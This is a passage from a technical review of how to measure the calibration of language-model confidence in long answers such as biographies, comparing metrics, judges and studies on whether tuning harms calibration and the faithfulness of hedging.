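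The judge's errors can also skew the score. When ChatGPT judged ChatGPT's biographies using retrieved passages, it scored them at 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators, mostly because it accepted unsupported claims. Without the passages, it scored them at 90.1%. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims than a judge based on the much smaller LLaMA 7B, but the smaller judge's overall score was closer to the human one, at 58.7%, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected.

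Even random errors by the judge distort a calibration test, because each wrong verdict counts against a particular confidence. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, claims that are right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so a calibrated model will look overconfident in its surest claims. A lenient judge hides overconfidence. The worst case is a judge that makes the same factual errors as the tested model, because it marks as true the false claims about which the model is most confident. Newer studies use stronger judges (for example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5), but it is still sensible to have people check a sample of the verdicts at each level of confidence.

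### SALT, a test without a judge

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid the splitter, the search and the judge. Their benchmark, SALT, uses computer-generated tasks that each have exactly one correct long output. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing another kind of matrix product, predicting a program's return value, deriving truth values from logical formulas, replacing every letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, and listing all the words of a certain kind in a passage.

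The model puts its final answer between fixed markers. A program splits the answer at commas or spaces into units, such as single numbers in a matrix, and compares each unit with the one at the same position in the correct output. Marking a unit right or wrong requires no judgement, and the evidence is never missing. The same output can also be scored line by line.

A drawback of exact comparison by position is that if a model leaves out one word early in a list, every later word counts as an error. When Amit and colleagues let a program align the two sequences first, accuracy rose in all tasks, most noticeably in logic. They kept the strict rule because they consider a correct value in the wrong place an error in practice.

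Clean labels matter for AUROC as well as ECE. Amit and colleagues show that if a share e of the labels is wrong at random, and the sample has equal numbers of right and wrong units, an AUROC of A moves towards 0.5 by about

e × |2A − 1|

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect signal would have a measured AUROC of 0.90, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.74, and a useless one would stay at 0.50. Label noise therefore shrinks the differences between models, including the difference between a model before and after tuning.

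Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, but all were instruction-tuned or reasoning models, so SALT's results can't show what preference tuning does to a base model. Computing matrix products is also very different from writing biographies. The design would still suit a comparison of a model before and after preference tuning, because the task determines what a correct answer must contain and a model has little freedom to leave out the parts it has low confidence in.

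### One biography before and after tuning

Once every claim has a verdict, the researcher assigns each claim a confidence using one of the measures described earlier, such as agreement among new samples or P(True). The confidence and the verdict must apply to the same wording of the claim. If the rewriting step added a detail, the token probabilities from the original sentence do not cover that detail.

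*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applies the usual definition of calibration to single claims instead of whole answers. In an invented example, a model writes a biography containing ten claims. Before tuning, it is 90% confident in six claims, five of which are true, and 50% confident in the other four, two of which are true. After tuning, it writes the same ten claims but is 95% confident in each, although only seven are true.

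The ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.25:

before: 0.6 × |5/6 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |2/4 − 0.50| = 0.04

after: |7/10 − 0.95| = 0.25

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the confidences, also gets worse (a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0):

before: (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.186

after: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.273

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Seven true and three false claims make 21 pairs. Before tuning, the true claim has higher confidence in 10 pairs, the false claim has higher confidence in 2, and 9 are ties, so the AUROC is (10 + 4.5) / 21 = 0.69. After tuning, all 21 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.50, the same as random guessing.

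Accuracy is 70% both times, so the tuning in this example harmed only the confidences. But it harmed them in two ways, by making them too high and by making them all the same. The Brier score reflects both. If all claims in a bin have the same confidence, it equals

a(1 − a) + Σ w × (accuracy in bin − confidence)² − Σ w × (accuracy in bin − a)²

where a is the overall accuracy and w is the share of claims in the bin. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, and the third is the credit for separating reliable claims from unreliable ones. Before tuning the three terms are 0.210, 0.003 and 0.027. Afterwards they are 0.210, 0.063 and 0. About two-thirds of the rise in the Brier score comes from miscalibration, and the rest from the lost separation.

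### When the tuned model leaves claims out

The example assumes that both versions of the model write the same claims, but a tuned model may leave out facts it is unsure of, just as it may decline short questions. Suppose tuning changes no confidence levels, but the model now omits the four claims at 50%. It writes only the six claims at 90%, five of which are true. Accuracy improves from 70% to 83%, yet the ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.067, because the four omitted claims were perfectly calibrated and had lowered the average error.

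Omitting claims can also make a miscalibrated model look better. If the overconfident version leaves out the same four claims, it writes six at 95% confidence, five of which are true, and its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.117. An evaluator can instead ask both versions about the same fixed list of claims, here the original ten, including any they would leave out.

| Effect of tuning | ECE on the claims it writes | ECE on the fixed list |
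| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Omits four doubtful claims | 0.067 | 0.04 |
| Raises every confidence to 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Raises every confidence to 0.95 and omits four claims | 0.117 | 0.25 |

A study of what preference tuning does to confidence needs the fixed list, because only the fixed list shows whether the model's confidence in particular facts has changed. The model's own claims are the better test of how far a reader can trust the text it produces. Neither can replace the other, since a tuned model could easily do better on one and worse on the other.

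If all the claims in a fixed list come from the base model's biographies, the list includes the base model's own mistakes, which makes that model look more overconfident than one that makes different mistakes. SimpleQA has the same problem because its questions were selected from those GPT-4 got wrong. Taking equal numbers of claims from both versions of the model makes the list fairer. A list copied from Wikipedia would contain only true claims, so it couldn't reveal overconfidence unless someone added false ones. Sequence probability is also awkward to use with a fixed list, because the model has to score sentences it might never write.

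Some accuracy scores also account for omission. SAFE's measure, F1@K, combines the share of supported claims with a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. With K set to 7, the biography scores 0.82 with all ten claims and 0.77 with only the surest six, even though a larger share of the six is true. F1@K penalizes a model for saying too little, but it doesn't measure confidence.

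### Combining many biographies

The simplest way to score many answers is to pool all their claims, but this gives longer answers more weight. Suppose a model writes two biographies and is 90% confident in every claim. It makes 30 claims about a famous person, 27 of them true, and 10 claims about an obscure one, 3 of them true. Pooled, 30 of 40 claims are true and the ECE is 0.15. If each biography has equal weight, the accuracy is 60% and the ECE is 0.30. A tuned model that writes more about famous people could improve its pooled score for that reason alone.

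Averaging a separate ECE for each biography works poorly, because a few claims aren't enough to measure how often a model is right. If a calibrated model makes two independent claims in each biography, both at 50% confidence, half the time both will be true or both false. In those cases the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5, so the model's average ECE across all the biographies is 0.25 instead of zero. It is better to pool the claims from all the biographies and weight each claim by one over the number of claims in its biography.

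Pooling claims from different answers changes what AUROC measures. Suppose a model is 90% confident in ten claims about a famous person, nine of them true, and 40% confident in ten claims about an obscure one, four of them true. The pooled AUROC is 0.77, but within each biography all the confidences are equal and the AUROC is 0.50. The model's confidence is lower for the person it gets wrong more often, but it can't help a reader find the false claims in either biography. On SALT, the within-answer AUROC of many models was between 0.45 and 0.7 for single units, where 0.5 is chance. Pooled AUROC was clearly higher for whole lines than for single units.

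Claims in the same text also depend on one another. A model that picks the wrong profession for someone will probably invent matching employers and awards. Amit and colleagues showed errors spreading in the DNA task, even though the right letter there never depends on the earlier output. When they replaced correct letters in a model's partial answer with wrong ones, the model made more mistakes afterwards. The harm from corrupting correct letters was at least twice the benefit of correcting wrong ones.

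Treating dependent claims as independent therefore makes a result look more certain than it is. If 100 biographies contain 30 claims each and the correctness of two claims from the same text has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9

so the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 770 independent ones. The usual remedy is to resample whole answers. The researcher draws 100 biographies at random with replacement, keeps all the claims in each, recalculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an uncertainty range. For a checkpoint pair, each draw should pick a person and keep both models' biographies of that person, so that the range applies to the difference between the models.

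### How a low ECE can hide collapsed confidences

In the worked example, the tuned model gave every claim a confidence of 0.95. Lowering all ten values to 0.70 would reduce the ECE from 0.25 to zero, better than the 0.04 before tuning. But the AUROC would still be 0.50, because all the claims would still have the same confidence, and the Brier score would be 0.210, worse than the 0.186 before tuning.

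A low ECE can hide large errors in confidence, as ChatGPT's biographies show. If ChatGPT had given every claim 58% confidence, its ECE with each biography weighted equally would have been close to zero. Yet only 16% of its claims about the most obscure people were supported, compared with 80% for the best known. Because all the claims would have fallen in a single bin, overconfidence about the obscure people would have cancelled out underconfidence about the well-known ones.

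A milder version of this occurs in real measurements. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Qwen2 7B rated its confidence in each claim from 0 to 10 for answers on a range of topics, with an ECE of 0.035 and an AUROC of 0.63. Agreement among new samples had a worse ECE, 0.063, but a much better AUROC, 0.82, and a better Brier score. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor the self-ratings, even though they are worse at separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

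In SALT, Amit and colleagues found a similar conflict when they replaced each confidence with the accuracy of its bin in a separate part of the data. This gave the lowest ECE of all the methods they compared but worsened the ranking. They report each score after whichever adjustment suits it best, so their main ECE results don't show how overconfident the models were originally. Without adjustment, the ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to over 0.5 near the end. Reasoning models had a lower ECE than comparable instruction-tuned ones but a worse AUROC, and their higher accuracy statistically explained the lower ECE.

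### Scoring answers that are partly correct

Some qualities of a long answer, such as coherence or completeness, don't divide into true and false claims. A single confidence for the whole answer is ambiguous, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. "70%" could mean a 70% chance that the answer is entirely correct, or certainty that 70% of it is correct.

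Their solution is to use a distribution. An evaluator, usually GPT-4, grades each answer on a short scale, for example from 0 to 5. The tested model supplies a probability for each grade, either by grading its own answer several times or by comparing it with other answers it has sampled. For each grade s, the researchers calculate an ordinary ECE for the statement "this answer deserves grade s", then average these according to how common the grades are:

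ECE-M = Σ P(grade = s) × ECE(s)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers a 10% chance of being poor, 30% of being fair and 60% of being good, and the evaluator finds 20 poor, 50 fair and 30 good. The gaps are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the ECE-M is

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.21

This measure treats the grades as unrelated categories, so mistaking a poor answer for a good one counts the same as mistaking a fair answer for a good one. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between the expected and actual grades, and a score for how well the model picks out its good answers.

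The generalized ECE proposed by Wang and Holmes doesn't need grades. It uses their similarity measure, described earlier, as a utility. If u is an answer's average similarity to the model's own samples, and f(u) is the average similarity to the real reference among all answers with the same u, then

generalized ECE = average of |f(u) − u|

If a model's biographies have an average agreement of 0.8 with its other samples but only 0.6 with the reference texts, the model is overconfident by 0.2. When the utility is 1 for an answer with the same meaning and 0 for any other, the formula reduces to the ordinary ECE for semantic confidence.

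Both methods can score texts that can't usefully be judged as a list of facts, but the result depends on the evaluator's grades or the choice of utility. GPT-4's grades agreed better with human judgements than the standard automatic score did on three of Huang and colleagues' four datasets, and worse on the fourth. Whole-answer scores can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the claims in a biography have 90% confidence and are right half the time, while the other half have 50% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the answer looks perfectly calibrated even though the more confident claims are less accurate and a reader who relied on them would be misled.

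## Measured calibration in biographies and other long answers

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 measured calibration in biographies, encyclopedia-style paragraphs and long scientific solutions. Many tuned models had large calibration errors on single claims, but agreement on the final answer to a scientific question, a narrower measure, was well calibrated. None of the studies isolates the effect of preference tuning. Only one compares a base model with its tuned version claim by claim, and that version had only supervised tuning.

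### A base model and its conversation-tuned version

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, assembled a test set called CAT, which has eight tasks with answers ranging from phrases to paragraphs. Three call for longer output. In BioGen, models write biographies of 183 people, and in WikiGen they write encyclopedia-style paragraphs about 100 subjects such as events and objects. QAMPARI asks 1,000 questions with many right answers, such as which characters first appeared in a video game. The biographies and WikiGen paragraphs are still fairly short, averaging 77 and 104 tokens for Llama 2 7B.

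The prompts included worked examples to show the base models what kind of text to write. For BioGen and WikiGen, GPT-3.5 split each text into claims and found the passage each claim came from. Liu and colleagues used the length-normalized probability of that passage as the confidence in the claim, and had GPT-4 check the claim against Wikipedia. The passage seems to be a whole sentence, in which case all claims from the same sentence get the same confidence.

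The table compares LLaMA 13B, a base model, with Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on conversations that users shared. The last two columns show each model's accuracy on the half of its answers or claims with the highest confidence.

| Task | Output | ECE, LLaMA | ECE, Vicuna | Surest half right, LLaMA | Surest half right, Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | Phrase | 0.123 | 0.204 | 40.2% | 24.6% |
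| SciQ | Phrase | 0.117 | 0.244 | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| TriviaQA | Phrase | 0.133 | 0.186 | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Sentence | 0.121 | 0.200 | 36.2% | 55.2% |
| WikiQA | Sentence | 0.114 | 0.211 | 34.7% | 42.1% |
| BioGen | Paragraph | 0.128 | 0.229 | 27.5% | 38.0% |
| WikiGen | Paragraph | 0.124 | 0.168 | 77.3% | 82.2% |
| QAMPARI | List | 0.291 | 0.268 | 29.3% | 30.5% |

Vicuna was worse calibrated on seven of the eight tasks. The rise in ECE averaged about 0.09 for phrases and sentences and 0.04 for the three longer tasks, so there is no sign that the harm grows with length. The rise was large for biographies, though. Vicuna's ECE there was 0.229, well above the range of 0.105 to 0.169 for the six base models that wrote biographies. Its ECE was barely outside the base models' range on WikiGen and inside it on QAMPARI.

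The biographies are in one respect better evidence of a calibration loss than the phrase tasks. Vicuna's surest answers on the phrase tasks were right less often than LLaMA's, so lower accuracy may explain part of its higher ECE there. In biographies, Vicuna's surest claims were right more often than LLaMA's. If its other claims were also more accurate by a similar amount, and both models were overconfident throughout, Vicuna's average confidence was about 20 points higher than LLaMA's.

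However, confidence here means probability per token, which would also rise if conversation tuning had only made Vicuna's style more uniform. Liu and colleagues didn't measure agreement among repeated biographies, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from their data. Using probability per token probably also explains why even the base models weren't close to calibrated, unlike most of the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on short answers.

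Liu and colleagues mention no preference stage in Vicuna's training. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of supervised tuning with conversation data, which apparently can damage claim-level calibration before any preference tuning. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning did most of the harm to LLaMA 7B's calibration.

Model size had no consistent effect in longer text. On biographies, LLaMA's ECE fell from 0.143 at 7 billion parameters to 0.105 at 30 billion, but on WikiGen it rose from 0.102 to 0.165. The largest model ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have affected its probabilities.

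### Whole answers look better calibrated than their claims

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, published in December 2025, covers seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answers to questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and descriptions of things people had asked chatbots about (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results.

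The researchers measured calibration for whole answers as well as the usual single claims. For whole answers, they compared the average confidence in an answer's claims with the share of those claims that were true. The table gives both ECEs for biographies by the three smallest models.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, claims | Llama 3 8B, answers | Mistral 7B, claims | Mistral 7B, answers | Qwen2 7B, claims | Qwen2 7B, answers |
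| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of new samples that support the claim | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| The same, leaving out silent samples | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.422 | 0.387 | 0.417 | 0.388 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.302 | 0.160 | 0.293 | 0.198 |
| P(True), with the topic | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.248 | 0.083 | 0.265 | 0.148 |
| Self-rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.445 | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.407 |

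ECE is higher for claims than for whole answers in all 15 pairs, and in 41 of the 45 pairs across the three datasets. Opposite errors cancel out in an average, so the size of the drop is a clue to the kind of error. For Mistral, the ECE of P(True) with the topic falls to a third of its claim-level value, which suggests that many of its errors cancelled out. The ECE of Mistral's self-ratings hardly falls, as expected if the model was overconfident about nearly everything and so had few opposite errors to cancel. Only about 40% of its claims were true, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average self-rating was roughly 85%.

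Calibration was even worse when a single P(True) question covered an entire biography. The ECE was then about 0.45 for all three models.

Measured calibration can depend more on the subject of the answers than on the model. Qwen2 7B's self-ratings had an ECE of 0.415 on biographies and 0.035 on LongFact, probably because more of its LongFact claims were true, not because it judged its own knowledge better there. Its Brier score of 0.117 on LongFact suggests that well over 80% of the claims were true, compared with about half in the biographies. Average ratings of around 90% on both datasets would produce both ECEs.

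Model size affects the calibration of some confidence signals but not others. The ECE of self-ratings on biographies fell from 0.415 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 0.114 for the 72-billion-parameter version, but the ECE of the share of supporting samples stayed at 0.11.

The paper treats an ECE near 0.01 as typical of a well-calibrated model and describes the best signal's ECE of around 0.10 as a significant gap. Wrong labels may explain part of that gap, since the researchers found a combined error rate of 6.4% for splitting and checking in a manual check.

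All seven models are finished releases, so the study doesn't isolate preference tuning.

### Confidence from the start of an answer to its end

The same researchers split the claims in each answer, in order, into five equal parts and averaged the confidence in each part. P(True) and self-ratings fell as the answer went on, while agreement with new samples was lowest in the middle. They suggest this is because answers tend to open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which many samples repeat. The middle contains specific facts about someone's life and career, and different samples include different ones. Earlier work based on token probabilities had instead found that confidence rose over long texts.

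The fall in confidence is in the right direction, since Min and colleagues found that later claims in a biography are less reliable. But a model stays calibrated only if its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy, and the averages alone don't show whether it did.

Tuning can change the length of answers, which can distort comparisons of calibration before and after tuning. Suppose a model is 90% confident and 80% right in its first ten claims, and 85% confident and 60% right in the next ten. A biography that stops after ten claims has an ECE of 0.10, and one with all twenty has an ECE of 0.175. If preference tuning only made the model write the longer version, it would still appear to have damaged calibration. Researchers can avoid this by cutting both models' texts at the same number of claims.

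### The same biographies scored with different signals

Bouchard and colleagues had five assistants write biographies of 500 people and scored the claims with 14 signals. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the biographies into claims and checked each one against the person's Wikipedia article. The table shows the ECE for five of the signals.

| Signal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
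| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New biographies entail the claim | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| New biographies don't contradict it | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Entailment as a share of entailment and contradiction | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| PageRank in a graph of claims and biographies | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

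The first three signals, which all compare a claim directly with ten new biographies, have ECEs from 0.10 to 0.61. Across all 14 signals, the range is 0.09 to 0.78. The most extreme values have little to do with what the models know. PageRank divides a total of 1 among everything in the graph, so each claim's score is close to zero and the ECE nearly equals the share of true claims (0.71 compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash). PageRank scores therefore can't be read as probabilities, but they still rank Gemini's claims almost as well as entailment does, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.79.

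Llama 4's ECE of 0.61 is odd. About 31% of its claims were false, so overconfidence can add at most about 0.31 to the ECE, and at least 0.30 must come from underconfidence. But a signal that counts silence in a claim's favour should rarely be too low, and its ECE for the other four models is between 0.16 and 0.27. The published figures may contain a mistake, because several of Llama 4's sentence-level results are identical to its claim-level results.

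Even without these extremes, the choice of signal can change the ECE more than tuning does. Switching from entailment to non-contradiction raises GPT-4o mini's ECE by 0.17, while Vicuna and LLaMA differ by 0.10 on biographies. The choice also changes which model looks best. GPT-4o has the highest ECE of the five models under entailment and the lowest under stated confidence.

The signal could even determine whether tuning appears to help or to harm. Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true both before and after tuning, and that tuning makes its repeated biographies more alike. Average confidence then changes like this (the numbers are invented):

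| Signal | Average before | Average after | Gap to accuracy before | Gap to accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 too low | None |
| Non-contradiction | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 too high | 0.25 too high |

Tuning appears to improve calibration if we use only entailment, but to worsen it if we use only non-contradiction. A loss is therefore more convincing if it appears on both kinds of signal, because they give opposite scores to a claim that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

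The unit of scoring has a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.21 for single claims and 0.45 for whole sentences from the same biographies. While 72% of the claims were true, only 46% of the sentences were, because a sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was above 90% for both claims and sentences, even though the sentences were much more likely to be wrong.

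To check the grading, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models. The first grader had marked half of these claims as correct. The two graders disagreed on 8% to 11% of the claims, so small differences in ECE between models mean little. All five models in the study were finished assistants, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning either.

### Long solutions to scientific questions

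Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested much longer answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models with public weights on science and mathematics questions. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

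In a first experiment, which included base models, Müller and colleagues had the models answer multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. Instruction tuning worsened the ECE in most model families, but not in Mistral's, and many tuned models put almost all their probability on a single letter. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were calibrated about as well as base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but had no access to the training details.

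Müller and colleagues left the base models out of their second experiment, which measured confidence in long answers, because these models couldn't follow the task well enough. Their comparison of models before and after tuning therefore covers only single-letter answers.

The remaining models wrote ten responses to each prompt, for 250 questions from each of seven datasets. On the four multiple-choice datasets they assessed each option in a separate response, so a model that completed everything produced 47,500 responses. About 14 such models would produce the total of 685,000, so not all 20 can have answered every question at length.

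Müller and colleagues compared four signals on the same responses: stated confidence, P(True), claim-conditioned probability multiplied over the whole text, and agreement on the final answer. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated.

Stated confidence took only a few values, most of them high. In the instruction-tuned models it had no relation to accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions.

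The failure of the multiplied token scores is unsurprising, since such a product shrinks as the text gets longer.

To measure agreement on arithmetic questions, a follow-up prompt extracts the final number from each response, and the confidence is the share of the ten responses that give the same number. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt is used to classify each response as accepting or rejecting the option it discusses. Three out of four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time.

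The confidence therefore applies to a short answer at the end of a long text. A 2,000-token solution can contain a wrong constant and two sign errors that cancel out, and still reach the right result. Müller and colleagues didn't score the steps, and they excluded methods that give a confidence for each claim. Their result is closer to the findings on short questions than to those on biographies, where every claim counts.

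Besides ECEs and calibration plots, Müller and colleagues report the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when calibration is poor. If a model's accuracy is always half its confidence, the correlation is 1, but claims at 90% confidence are right only 45% of the time.

Their finding suggests that tuned models can be well calibrated on final answers even after long reasoning. It doesn't show that tuning preserves calibration, because the base models might have been better or worse calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models were overconfident on competition mathematics even when they reasoned first, so the result doesn't hold for every model and test.

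### The missing checkpoint comparison

None of the four studies scores a base model, its SFT version and its preference-tuned version on the claims in long answers. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their comparison ends with supervised tuning. Such a test could use the Mistral 7B line that Nakkiran and colleagues used for short questions, which has public checkpoints before SFT, after SFT and after DPO.

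A fourth model would make the comparison more informative. Researchers could train the SFT checkpoint further on only the preferred answers from the preference data, with the usual next-token loss and for the same number of steps. If this model lost as much calibration as the DPO model, the cause would probably be the additional training or the texts themselves. If only the DPO model lost calibration, the cause would more likely be learning from comparisons.

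All the models would write biographies of the same people, from famous to obscure, with the same worked examples in the prompt. The researchers would cut each biography off after the same number of claims and measure how often new samples agree with each claim. They would do this twice, once counting samples that don't mention the claim as disagreeing and once counting them as agreeing.

To find out whether confidence in particular facts has changed, researchers would also need a fixed list of claims, with equal numbers from each checkpoint, and a judge who doesn't know which model wrote each one. P(True) suits such a list better than agreement with new biographies, because those may seldom mention a fact that another model chose. The P(True) prompt should contain worked examples and present each claim the same way to every model.

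Another option is to turn each claim into a short question. Bouchard and colleagues tested this on biographies, where the method identified false claims poorly, partly because some questions have several right answers. Katherine Ryan, for example, has five professions. Anyone using this method would have to keep only questions with a single right answer.

On a fixed list of claims, the share that is true is the same for every checkpoint, so a change in average confidence can't be due to a change in accuracy. The researchers should report this average separately for true and false claims. If preference tuning raised confidence equally in both, the model would have become more confident but no better at telling them apart. It would have become better at this if its confidence rose only in the true claims.

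Biographies of about 500 people would be enough to detect an effect as large as Vicuna's. This estimate assumes that each biography contains 25 claims, that 70% of claims are true, and that the correctness of two claims in the same biography has a correlation of 0.1. The 95% margin of error for a difference in accuracy between two checkpoints is then about 2 percentage points with 500 people, compared with 5 with 100. Comparing the checkpoints person by person would probably narrow the margin further.

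The work would also be manageable. Bouchard and colleagues needed about two and a half hours on one modest graphics processor to compare the claims in each model's biographies with ten new samples. Four checkpoints would take about ten hours, plus the time to generate 22,000 biographies and check the claims in 2,000 of them.

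## Confident fabrication and the wording of doubt

People who read a model-written biography see only its sentences, not the model's token probabilities or other samples. Most of these sentences sound certain, and one that sounds certain but is false is a confident fabrication. Preference tuning could produce more of these by making the model surer of false claims, removing hedges from its prose, or making it add claims it can't support. There is decent evidence that preference data and reward models penalize expressions of doubt. It is less clear how much this changes the finished models, because few studies compare a model's wording just before and after preference tuning.

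### Three versions of one error

Suppose a biography says that a chemist studied in Uppsala, when in fact she studied in Lund. A researcher asks the model 20 more times where she studied (the numbers are invented):

| Type of error | New answers naming Uppsala | Wording in the biography | Confident fabrication? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed falsehood | 20 of 20 | "She studied in Uppsala." | Yes |
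| Unvoiced doubt | 8 of 20 | "She studied in Uppsala." | Yes |
| Hedged error | 8 of 20 | "She may have studied in Uppsala." | No |

When a model's samples agree on a false claim, the error can be detected only with an outside source. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" because the wording matches the model's internal state. To find out how common they are, researchers have to measure the calibration of semantic confidence by checking how often claims are false when the samples agree on them.

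Comparing the wording of a model's answer with other answers sampled for the same question reveals uncertainty that the wording omits, even when the correct answer is unknown. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes this omission as typical of language models, whose answers to a repeated question can diverge without any hedge in the text. But the comparison doesn't show which claims are false.

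If preference tuning raises the share of samples that name Uppsala from 40% to 95%, the plain sentence fits the model's confidence much better. A test of wording would therefore show an improvement even though a test of calibration would show a loss.

### Scoring the match between wording and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this comparison into a score. They define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it, judging only by the response. The model's confidence is the share of 20 new answers that don't contradict the claim. For a whole response, the score is

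faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

The agreed falsehood about Uppsala scores a perfect 1, and the unvoiced doubt scores 0.4. The hedged error scores 0.9 if readers take "may have" to mean 50%. None of these scores depends on whether the claim is true.

If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so this average would rise even if tuning only made the model's samples more alike. Yona and colleagues therefore use a corrected version, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and weights the bins equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5 regardless of its confidence.

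One study tested three Gemini and two GPT models on short factual questions, using another language model to judge decisiveness and contradictions. Without instructions to hedge, none of the five models expressed any uncertainty, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their wording matched their confidence. When the prompt asked for hedges where appropriate, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects. The models often hedged high-confidence answers and stated low-confidence ones without a hedge.

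A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because by the formula a model that attached the same 50% hedge to every answer would score 0.75, provided that all confidence levels occurred. Readers couldn't use such a hedge to decide which answers to check. cMFG can therefore reveal a model that never hedges, but a moderate rise doesn't show that the hedges are in the right places. Showing that also requires a correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

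All five models were instruction-tuned, so their lack of hedges can't be attributed to preference tuning.

### Wording before and after DPO

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. They also checked the judge more thoroughly. On 300 short answers with inserted hedges, their judge's ratings correlated at 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 scoring setup. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset.

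The models include two base models and three stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly documented assistant built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence, apparently over 50 combinations of dataset and prompt.

| Model | cMFG, no instruction | cMFG, best prompt | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
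| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning helps, because the instruction-tuned models score higher than their base models and Tulu's score rises from stage to stage. Tulu's score rises this way only with the best prompts, and DPO accounts for just 0.01 of the rise.

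Base Llama 3.1 used less certain wording on tasks where it was less confident. This correlation was weaker in Tulu after SFT and gone after DPO, which is the most direct sign that preference tuning can separate a model's wording from its confidence. But the correlation compares averages for whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether the model hedged the right answers within a dataset. Base Qwen also showed little correlation to begin with.

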